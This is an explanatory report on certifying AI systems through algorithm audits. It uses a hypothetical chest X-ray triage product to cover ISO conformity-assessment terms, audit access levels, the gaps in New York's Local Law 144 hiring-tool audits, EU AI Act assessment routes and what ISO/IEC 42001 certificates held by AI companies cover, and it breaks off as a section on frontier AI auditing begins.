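# Certifying AI systems on the basis of algorithm audits: what certifying bodies can and cannot guarantee

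## Audits, certificates and the organisations that issue them

An algorithm audit systematically examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against criteria set beforehand, and produces findings. A certificate is a formal statement, from an organisation independent of the maker, that a particular thing meets specified requirements. Companies have long sought certificates for electrical goods, organic food and their own quality-control departments. Researchers, regulators and a young auditing industry now want to extend the practice to AI. Part of the pressure comes from law. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to put high-risk systems through an assessment before releasing them on the European market.

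Suppose a small company sells software that flags chest X-rays for urgent reading. A radiologist in a busy hospital may not reach an image for hours, so the software scores each one as it arrives and moves the worrying ones, such as those showing a collapsed lung, to the front of the queue. If it misses a collapsed lung, that patient waits behind people with nothing wrong. Flagging too many images fills the front of the queue with healthy people, and urgent patients then wait roughly as long as they would without the software. Most of the company's customers cannot check how well the software works themselves, so the company seeks a certificate in addition to meeting the requirements of medical-device law.

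### Testing, auditing, certifying, licensing

*Conformity assessment* (2020), known in the trade as ISO/IEC 17000, sets out the standard vocabulary. The document comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards that national standards bodies vote on.

The broadest term is conformity assessment, which means any demonstration that a product, process, set of data, claim, person or organisation fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated. It can be as exact as "flag at least 95 per cent of the collapsed lungs in this set of images" or as loose as "manage risks appropriately". Conformity assessment does not cover requirements that nobody stated. If the people who wrote the rules for X-ray software did not consider portable X-ray machines, for example, even a faultless assessment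 can leave those machines out.

Testing is one activity under that heading. A tester follows a procedure to determine one or more characteristics of the object, for example by running the software on 2,000 images that radiologists have already labelled and counting the collapsed lungs it missed. The count alone doesn't establish whether the software conforms to requirements. An inspector examines the object and judges whether it conforms, either to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones.

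An auditor gathers information relevant to the requirements and evaluates how far the object of the audit fulfils them. This information can include test results, interviews with engineers, training records and the log of complaints from hospitals. The requirements have to exist before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor would not know what to collect.

Writers on AI tend to use "audit" more loosely. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) includes monitoring a system and reducing its risks in the practice, and distinguishes seven levels of access that an auditor might have. At the lowest level, the auditor works from checklists without access to the algorithm. At the highest, the auditor sees everything the developers see, including the model's design and training data. Two laws the paper compares require different levels of access. The EU's Digital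 Services Act requires audits of how online platforms manage risk, which need only the lowest level. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a comparison of results between groups of people, which needs the fourth. A company audited under either law can truthfully tell its customers that it has had an algorithm audit.

An audit is only one step towards certification. Someone must then review the findings, decide whether they show that the object meets the requirements, and, if so, issue a statement to that effect. ISO calls issuing this statement attestation. A maker's attestation of its own product is a declaration. Certification is "third-party attestation", which means the issuer is independent of the maker. Accreditation is also third-party attestation, but of an assessment body, such as a certifier. It is a statement that the body is competent, impartial and consistent at particular assessment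 tasks. An accreditor who examines the certifier of the X-ray software need not assess the software itself.

A licence, unlike a certificate, is a permission. The Ethiopian Ministry of Health's *Quality Management*, part of a training course for health workers, explains that a government authority grants a licence, and nobody may provide the service without one. It defines certification as recognition, by a governmental or non-governmental body, that a person or organisation meets requirements fixed in advance. In practice the two overlap. ISO notes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries. For certain products, EU law requires an assessment by a "notified body", a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest that certifying an AI system as trustworthy or responsible "may be akin to the granting of an organizational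 licence". The two are still worth distinguishing, because a certifier makes a factual statement rather than granting permission.

### First, second and third parties

ISO classes assessors as first, second or third parties according to their relationship to the object being assessed. The first party provides the object or is itself the object, and this category includes the object's designers, owners, investors and advertisers. The second party has a user's interest in the object, like a hospital thinking of buying the X-ray software. ISO also puts consumer organisations in this category, along with regulators who enforce consumer-protection law, though they may seem like neutral outsiders. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

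The type of audit depends on who controls the work. If the X-ray company brings in an outside consultant to run its internal audit, and the consultant works on the company's behalf and under its control, that is a first-party audit, regardless of whose letterhead is on the report. The same consultant working under a hospital's control would be doing a second-party audit. According to a matrix on Standards Portal, a website of the American National Standards Institute, the maker can declare conformity, test and inspect, but cannot certify or accredit. "Self-certified" is therefore a contradiction in this vocabulary, because what the maker has issued is a declaration.

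ISO defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and the definition doesn't mention money or contracts. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) interviewed practitioners about what a fairness certificate for language software should cover. Their paper, *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, adopts ISO's definition of certification, but it also quotes a stricter account of third-party auditors as having "no obligation or contractual relationship to the audit target". An ordinary certification body doesn't meet that standard, because the company that wants the certificate is its client. A purchasing officer who reads "third-party certified" may well have the stricter sense of independence in mind, but a certificate under ISO's rules implies only the looser one.

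### From scheme owner to relying party

The X-ray certificate starts with a scheme owner, the organisation that develops and maintains the scheme. A scheme is a set of rules that specifies what kind of object it covers, what requirements apply and how to assess whether they are met. The owner can be a government authority, a trade association, a group of certifiers or a single certifier, and it need not run the scheme day to day. Suppose an association of medical-software companies owns this one. The association has decided what share of collapsed lungs the software must flag, on which images, and what paperwork the maker must keep. It has more influence than anyone else in the chain over what the certificate means, though the hospital may never learn its name.

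ISO writes standards that scheme owners can build on. It does not certify anyone, although it is often mistaken for a certifier, and it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. "ISO-certified" on a brochure can only mean that another organisation certified the company against an ISO standard.

The certification body takes the company's application, arranges the evaluation, decides whether to certify, and can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. Auditors carry out the evaluation and report what the evidence shows. For AI, it is not yet obvious to everyone that these are separate roles. Koshiyama and colleagues list among their open questions who the certifying authorities would be and how, "if at all", they would differ from the auditor. Older industries have an answer in ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the standard for bodies that certify products, processes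 and services (ISO/IEC 17065), which treats evaluation, review and the certification decision as distinct steps.

An accreditation body may have checked the certifier. According to ISO, this is usually the national accreditation body of the country where the certifier issues the certificate. Certifiers can choose not to apply for accreditation, so a hospital with a certificate can't assume that anyone has checked the certifier. ISO advises companies to check for accreditation when they choose a certifier, but adds that a certifier without it isn't necessarily disreputable.

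Accreditation bodies evaluate one another. They recognise each other's work through an international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), which replaced the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation on 1 January 2026 and kept their system of peer evaluation. In its guidance *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, the US accreditation body ANAB expects the old organisations' marks to remain in use until at least 1 January 2029.

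Relying parties are the people who act on a certificate without seeing the evidence behind it. ISO lists the groups with an interest in certification: the certifier's clients, those clients' customers, governments, non-governmental organisations and the public. For the X-ray software, that means the hospital's purchasing office, the radiologist who lets the software set the order of the morning's work, perhaps an insurer, and patients who will never hear of the certificate. Freiberger and Buchmann give the usual economic reason for certification. The maker knows far more about the system than its users, who have no practical way to catch up, and a certificate narrows that gap.

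### Confidence, trust and guarantee

How much an audit can guarantee is disputed. Akula and Garibay (2021), two researchers at the University of Central Florida, take an ambitious view in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*. They write that the overall goal of an audit is to "boost confidence or guarantee trust in the underlying system", and that a certification process may then document the result. They go further in their introduction, describing the algorithm audit as "the formal guarantee that algorithms are legal, ethical, and safe".

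Confidence, trust and guarantee are different things. Confidence is how strongly someone believes a claim, and evidence can justify raising it. An auditor who has watched the software catch 190 of 200 collapsed lungs ought to be more confident in it than before, and can try to work out how much more.

Trust is a willingness to depend on something. A hospital trusts the software when it lets the software order the queue and stops glancing at the images near the bottom. It may do so because of evidence, but also because of habit, a low price or another hospital's recommendation. An auditor cannot guarantee trust, because the hospital is free to withhold it. Trust alone would also be a poor thing to guarantee, since a hospital can trust software that misses half the collapsed lungs.

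A guarantee is a promise that something will turn out a certain way, or that the guarantor will compensate for it if it doesn't. The guarantor must have something to lose if the promise is broken. A certifier can make a hospital much more confident in an AI system without promising the hospital anything.

The wording varies between texts. Koshiyama and colleagues use almost the same sentence as Akula and Garibay, but they write "improve confidence or ensure trust" and call the audit a "formal assurance" rather than a "formal guarantee". In *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, an undated post on OECD.AI, the goal is to "ensure the trustworthiness of the underlying system". This is a different claim, because trustworthiness is a property of the software, which could be trustworthy without being audited or trusted. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues expect any progress in auditability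 to increase society's trust in AI, a prediction about public opinion that a survey could test.

ISO, which writes the rules for certifiers, promises less. It says the overall aim of certification is "to give confidence to all interested parties" that the object fulfils specified requirements. A note in its vocabulary adds that such an assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Akula and Garibay also claim less later in their paper, where they say certification verifies that a system, method or organisation "meets a set of requirements". Koshiyama and colleagues point out that an audit can concern a single standard or code, so a system that conforms to it may still break a law that the auditors never considered. A certificate that a system meets a set of requirements therefore does not establish that it is "legal, ethical, and safe", and readers need other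 evidence for that.

### What a hospital might take the certificate to mean

Suppose the X-ray company gets its certificate. It is one page long, and it states that version 3.2 of the software conforms to the association's scheme. People at the hospital might take that to mean any of the following:

- The company keeps orderly records, trains its staff and has a procedure for complaints.
- Somebody outside the company ran the software on real X-rays, and it flagged nearly all the urgent ones.
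- It will flag nearly all the urgent ones here too, on this hospital's ageing machines and with its unusually elderly patients.
- It works as well for women as for men.
- The version the hospital installs is the one the auditors examined, and the certificate will also hold for the update due in March.
- The law allows the hospital to use it on patients.
- Nobody who stood to gain from a pass had a hand in the decision.
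- Patients with collapsed lungs will see a doctor sooner than they do now.
- If one of them doesn't, and dies, the certification body will share the blame and the bill.

The purchasing officer, the head of radiology and the hospital's lawyer could each choose a different item on this list and all approve the purchase without noticing that they disagree.

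## How audit findings become a certification decision

The hospital's one-page certificate is based on a file of evidence, and several people used their judgement to decide what went into it. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) sets out one version of the process. ForHumanity is a non-profit that writes certification schemes for AI and licenses them to certification bodies.

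### Agreeing what to examine

The X-ray company applies to the certification body and proposes what the body should examine. Under ForHumanity's rules, their contract must define this "target of evaluation". The company draws a diagram of the data flowing through the system, marks which connected systems are in and out of scope, and justifies what it leaves out. It may not define the target in a way that is likely to mislead the public.

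Suppose the company proposes that the audit cover version 3.2 of the software, used on adults' X-rays from fixed machines. The company leaves out portable machines because it has few labelled images from them. But hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and some of those patients have collapsed lungs. If the certifier accepts the exclusion, the auditors will not test the software on those patients' images, however thorough the rest of the audit is.

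The certifier then writes a plan that lists the evidence it expects, schedules any tests and records planned departures from the scheme's usual methods.

The criteria come from the scheme owner. ForHumanity wants every criterion to have a yes-or-no answer, but what counts as a yes depends a good deal on the verb. A company has to do what a "shall" criterion demands. It can satisfy a "should" by following the recommendation or by documenting the risk of not following it and why that risk is tolerable. For a "may", it only has to record its choice, with the pros and cons. If the X-ray scheme says that makers should test on images from three manufacturers' machines, a company that does so complies, and so does one that tests on a single manufacturer's images and documents why the risk is tolerable.

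### Seven degrees of access

What auditors can find out depends on the access the company gives them. Akula and Garibay describe the seven degrees of access mentioned earlier, each adding to the one before.

| Degree | What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Checklists and information about how the company built the model, but no access to the model | Whether the development process followed the rules |
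| 2. Model access | The ability to run the model on made-up inputs | How the model responds to those inputs |
| 3. Input access | The real inputs from training and verification, without the correct answers | Whether groups get similar results, and whether small shifts in the inputs upset the model |
| 4. Output access | The correct answers as well | Whether the model makes more mistakes for some groups, whether its explanations are right, and how it compares with an alternative that the auditor builds |
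| 5. Parameter control | The ability to change the model's settings and retrain it, without knowing what type of model it is | How stable its decisions are, and how easily somebody could steal it |
| 6. Learning objective | Knowledge of what the training process aimed for and of most of the model's construction | How it behaves under stress, and what it trades off between accuracy, bias and privacy |
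| 7. White box | Everything, including the model's architecture | Whether the developers' measures to reduce risk work |

With the third degree of access, an auditor might learn that the X-ray software flags 12 per cent of women's images and 9 per cent of men's, but not which of those flags were right. The fourth degree adds the radiologists' labels, so the auditor can count the collapsed lungs that the software missed. An auditor with only the second degree could get the same kind of count by bringing labelled images from elsewhere. That would also be a fairer test, because the software was trained on some of the company's own images.

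Akula and Garibay recommend checklists where the stakes are low and fuller access as the danger grows. They think white-box access suits internal auditors and in-house consultants better because it requires sharing so much information. An outside auditor, whose independence gives the certificate much of its value, may therefore see less of the system than the company's own staff do.

### From evidence to findings

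The auditors now collect evidence. ForHumanity accepts contracts, correspondence, internal logs, procedure manuals, public documents and "physical testing". It does not accept a high-level policy as proof that a company follows it. Its definition of physical testing is surprisingly broad. It covers running a technical test, watching staff perform a task and reading records of past events, and the certifier can choose among them.

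Auditors also rarely have time to read everything. If the X-ray company has 300 complaints on file and mishandled ten of them, an auditor who reads 30 at random will miss all ten about a third of the time. The auditor will then report, truthfully, that the complaints in the sample were in order.

Say that the auditors of the X-ray software end up with three findings:

- The software flagged 190 of 200 collapsed lungs, which is exactly the 95 per cent that the scheme demands.
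- Two complaints in the sample have no record of a reply.
- When the engineers changed how version 3.1 adjusts the brightness of images, nobody reran the accuracy tests.

The second and third findings are nonconformities, and the auditors have to decide how serious they are. The X-ray scheme might borrow the grades in ISO/IEC 17021-1, ISO's standard for bodies that certify management systems. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. The missing replies look minor, but the missing retest is harder to grade. One auditor might reason that the omission did no harm because version 3.2 has since passed the accuracy test. Another might reason that a company that skipped the test once will skip it again, perhaps after the next update. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can also add up to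 a major one, so the auditors have to judge which belong together.

The certifier must verify that the company has corrected a major nonconformity before issuing a certificate, but for a minor one it can accept a plan to correct the problem. The X-ray company could therefore receive its certificate while the two hospitals that complained are still waiting for an answer.

ForHumanity separates correction from the audit more strictly. A company that wants advice on how to pass must get it from a firm other than its auditor.

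### Review and decision

Someone who took no part in the evaluation then reviews the file. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires this review and bars the evaluators from making the certification decision. The reviewer may catch careless work, or signs that an auditor has become too friendly with the engineers. But the reviewer mostly sees what the auditors wrote down. If they sampled 30 of 300 complaints and those 30 look in order, the reviewer has no reason to ask about the other 270.

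At the closing meeting that ForHumanity prescribes, the company gets either its certification or a letter of non-compliance. Our X-ray company passes because it has introduced a rule about retesting and promised to answer the complaints.

A competitor whose software flagged 199 of the 200 collapsed lungs, and which had no nonconformities, would get the same certificate. If our company's software had missed one more, it would have scored 94.5 per cent and failed. Radiologists sometimes disagree about what an X-ray shows, so the decision could depend on how one radiologist labelled one image. A hospital that sees only the certificate won't know any of this, or which recommendations the company declined to follow, or how much access the auditors had. The certifier can put much of that information in its report, but ForHumanity has it write two versions, a private one for the company and a public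 one. The applicable law determines what the public version must contain.

### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls for more public disclosure. It proposes the criterion audit, an independent, external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. The proposal is modelled on financial auditing, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on whether a company has presented its accounts fairly and in line with accepted standards. The criteria and at least some of the results must be public, and the auditors must have standardised training and accreditation. All the authors worked for BABL AI, which sells audits of this kind. They write from experience, and they acknowledge that wide adoption of audits is in their business interest.

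The audit has five steps. First, the auditor learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interview. The company then submits documents, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion on each criterion. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading communication logs or watching the company's staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The auditor can also state in the report what was out of scope and what level of assurance, or degree of confidence, the audit aimed for. Finally, the system receives a certificate.

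In this version of the audit, the X-ray company's engineers would run the 200 images themselves, and the auditor would check their work. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification and prefer it to direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests. They prefer it partly because it is efficient, and partly because an auditor who ran the tests would then have to judge their own testing. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. For example, an auditor who watches the engineers repeat their test will probably notice an invented number, but may not notice that the engineers picked 200 easy images.

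The yes-or-no criteria still require a lot of judgement. When Lam and colleagues applied their method to hiring software, they found that a company has to make a series of choices, such as whether success means getting an interview or getting the job, before it can calculate whether the software treats groups differently. The auditor has to decide whether the company's reasons for those choices are good enough.

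Lam and colleagues also give an example of a problem that a calculation could miss. Recruitment software shows candidates in pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact the people on page one. An auditor who looks only at the software's scores might not think to check who appears there. They therefore added criteria on the company's own risk assessment and on who in the company is accountable for bias, although the law they were working with requires neither.

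They admit that the industry isn't ready for this. Auditors mostly learn to make these judgements on the job, and little prevents a firm from making its audits easy to pass to win clients. AI auditing also has no widely adopted set of outcomes. A financial auditor can choose between four kinds of opinion, one of which is declining to give an opinion and explaining why. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act can choose "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With "positive with comments", the X-ray certifier could have told hospitals about the unanswered complaints.

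### New York's audits without a pass mark

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notices.

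The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the men's selection rate is 0.5 and the women's is 0.4. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a longstanding rule of thumb, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

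Local Law 144 sets no such threshold and involves no certification. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies with the law by publishing that number, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. In principle this gives job seekers more information than a certificate would, because they see the number itself rather than someone's verdict on it. But as Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules largely leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

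The first problem was finding the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each site. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study doesn't show that more than 90 per cent of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human decisions, for instance because the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each judges for itself whether the law covers its tool. An employer with no report on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have an audit it prefers not to show anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders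 cannot tell whether the employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers had a reason to publish selectively. A low ratio could help somebody sue them, and a lawsuit might cost more than the city's fines. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fell below 0.8.

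In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all the reports they could find up to November 2024, 44 in total, covering 116 audits. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding of nine low ratios out of 386. Those ratios came from 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ones could have come from as many as nine of the reports.

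Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations left them out. Gerchick and colleagues showed that if *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them advanced, and *x* applicants gave no details, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the example above, suppose that another 20 applicants did not give their sex and that all of them were women. If none of the 20 advanced, the women's rate would be 40/120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.

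On that worst-case assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios for which the researchers could do the calculation might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28 per cent.

The rules allow an auditor to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and in at least one audit the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Another auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

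The city caught little of this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department.

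Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and public posting. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

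### The European Union's routes

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Many are broad. For instance, a system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", which doesn't set a limit on how many collapsed lungs X-ray software may miss.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission, which then publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities presume that a system that conforms to such a standard meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. A provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, can demonstrate conformity in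 another way, but then it lacks this advantage. The X-ray association's scheme is not a harmonised standard, so its certificate creates no presumption of conformity under Article 40.

Who does the assessing depends on the type of system. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, distinguishes these cases:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
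| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU product law, such as many medical devices | Normally a notified body, following the procedure in that product's law | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the AI system as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which is not a certificate.

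If a biometric system goes to a notified body, that external body examines the same kinds of material. Annex VII of the Act entitles it to the training and test data where relevant, and it can demand more tests or run its own. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only when other checks have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons. On Akula and Garibay's scale, the notified body starts at about the fourth degree of access and uses the highest degrees only as a last resort.

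New York requires an independent auditor to examine hiring software, but no audit result counts as failing. The software does have to meet requirements in the EU, although the provider can be the only one to check that it does before it goes on sale.

The X-ray software belongs in the last row of the table. Medical-device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis, and the AI Act's requirements will become part of that assessment. The company can use this route only if a member state has designated a body for the kind of product it makes.

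High-risk systems listed in Annex III were originally due to comply by 2 August 2026. The EU delayed that deadline through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with the technical standards. The amended Act also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together, so that a company making an AI medical device could follow one set of standards for both. For machinery, the amendments remove many of the AI Act's obligations.

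The new timetable leaves a good deal of software outside the assessment. As Orrick notes, an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A company that starts selling hiring software to private employers in November 2027, and never substantially changes it, will not have to assess it under these rules.

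## What a certificate covers and how long it stays accurate

The X-ray company's certificate covers version 3.2 of its software when used on adults' images from fixed machines. The company could also get a certificate for the way it manages its work. The two would look much alike, each a single page with a logo, a date and the number of a standard or scheme. A hospital that receives either one needs to know what the certifier examined, because that determines what the hospital can conclude.

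### Four things to certify

A certifier can examine a product for a stated use, or a management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for directing some part of its work. In principle it can also examine a model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, without the rest of the product. Some researchers want auditors to examine whole AI companies.

| Object | What the hospital can conclude | What it might be tempted to conclude |
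|---|---|---|
| Management system | "At the time of the audit, the company's procedures for managing AI met the standard, within the stated scope." | "The company's AI is safe." |
| Product for a stated use | "Version 3.2 met the scheme's requirements for adults' X-rays from fixed machines." | "The software will work on our patients." |
| Model | "The model met the requirements when the auditors tested it on its own, with these settings." | "Any product that uses this model meets them too." |
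| Whole company | "Auditors examined the company's systems, hardware and management, and found that they met the stated requirements." | "Nothing this company does could cause a disaster." |

The sentences on the right may well be true, but the hospital would need other evidence for them. For example, the model in the X-ray software gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and ordinary code uses the scores to reorder the queue. If a programmer sorted the queue the wrong way round, the software would send the sickest patients to the back even if the model were faultless.

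The product certificate is probably the most informative one for the hospital, but it also goes out of date fastest. It covers only version 3.2, so it no longer applies after the update to version 3.3. A certificate for the management system still applies after the update because it doesn't cover a particular version.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Several large AI companies hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. Schellman, a certification body, compares the standard's structure to that of ISO's information security standard. Both have mandatory clauses, numbered 4 to 10, and an annex of controls, and both follow the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle.

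In rough outline, the X-ray company would start the cycle by deciding which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company would then assess the risks of its AI and, separately, the consequences for people and society, including patients whose collapsed lungs the software misses. It would give staff the training and resources they need, carry out its plans and monitor the results. It would also have to audit itself, have its managers review the findings, and correct whatever is wrong.

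Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risk, in nine areas. The controls include testing a system before release, checking the quality of data and giving users the information they need. A company compares its own measures with this list, then writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it has adopted and why it left out any others. For example, a company that buys its model ready-made might explain that some of the controls on training data are its supplier's responsibility.

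In the audit described earlier, nobody had rerun the accuracy tests after the engineers changed how the software adjusts brightness. A working management system ought to prevent that mistake in every future version, which no test of version 3.2 could do.

### The rules for the certifiers

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), governs the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, sets out the requirements of both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist for certifiers applying for accreditation.

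Each auditor must have worked in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI for at least one. Each also needs 24 hours of relevant training and some experience of auditing management systems. The team must understand machine learning and the client's business. Few people have audited many AI management systems yet, so for up to two years after the year of publication, a team leader can have experience of three information-security audits instead of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

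The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors study documents to learn how the company has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. In the second, they check that the company has implemented the system and follows its own policies and procedures. They must also check whether the company has identified the controls it needs and met its own objectives.

Before the audit, the company can tell the certifier that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If not, the audit has to wait until the company grants access. Otherwise, the company may receive a certificate even though no auditor has seen any of its code.

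The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also carry a notice that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The X-ray company could therefore mention the certificate on its website, but couldn't put the certification mark on the software or its packaging.

### How a certified company can ship an unsafe system

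Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept. The standard has no performance requirement like the X-ray association's, which is that software must flag 95 per cent of collapsed lungs.

Suppose the company decides that flagging 80 per cent of collapsed lungs is enough, because a radiologist will eventually look at every image. It writes down its reasons, considers the effects on patients and tests the software, which flags 82 per cent. Its managers accept the remaining risk. An auditor could object if the company had overlooked hospitals where images wait overnight. But if the company has considered those hospitals and still finds the risk acceptable, the auditor can't cite a minimum detection rate against it, because the standard doesn't set one. So the company can get its certificate even though its software misses 18 of every 100 collapsed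 lungs.

A company with stricter targets can also have an unsafe AI system. Its risk assessment covers only the failures somebody thought of. Its staff may follow a procedure in the cases the auditors sample and skip it in others, so every audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling. The certificate may not even cover the unsafe system, although ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. According to a note in the checklist, an audit of a management system also "is not a legal compliance audit".

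The certificate can still be useful, because a company that has to write down its reasons for accepting 80 per cent may be embarrassed into aiming higher. Whether certified companies have fewer accidents would have to be checked against accident data.

### What certified companies tell the public

ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, holds an ISO certificate for its AI management system. A footnote to *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025), an article by the company's general counsel, gives the certificate's scope as "limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI", which includes agents and other software built on the company's own models and on other companies'. The certificate covers ServiceNow "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", in accordance with version 1.0 of its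 statement of applicability, dated 22 August 2025. The main text of the article claims more broadly that the certification validates that "ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements".

The footnote is about how ServiceNow manages its AI, while "capabilities" are what the AI can do. A customer who read only the main text might reasonably think somebody had tested the products against a performance standard. Even the footnote doesn't list the controls ServiceNow adopted, so the customer would need the statement of applicability to find them.

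Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, described its own certificate more narrowly. Its announcement calls the certificate "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Schellman, which ANAB had accredited, issued the certificate. The announcement describes what was certified as "our AI management system" and refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate itself. On a support page, Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and directs users of its consumer products elsewhere. Someone with a free Claude account would therefore need to read the certificate to find out whether its scope includes that account.

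Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it had obtained certification for "both Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot". Azure AI Foundry Models is a service for finding and running AI models, many of them from other companies. The certificate covers Microsoft's management of that service and doesn't mean that each model in the catalogue has passed an audit. Oracle has also announced a certificate and names Oracle America, Inc. as its holder.

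A simple table would save customers some of the work of finding out what a certificate covers. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists ten products for businesses and governments and marks which security and privacy compliance frameworks cover each. ChatGPT Enterprise is in scope for all three of the frameworks listed for business products, and ChatGPT Business for only two, so customers can see that an assurance about one doesn't automatically extend to the other.

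### Mistaking a part for the whole

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion about an AI company even when it publishes the exact scope of an audit and the auditors' findings within that scope are correct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error, which means treating findings about a part of something, or a simplified version of it, as if they settled the question about the whole. The paper is about companies that develop the most capable AI systems, and it describes four ways of making this mistake.

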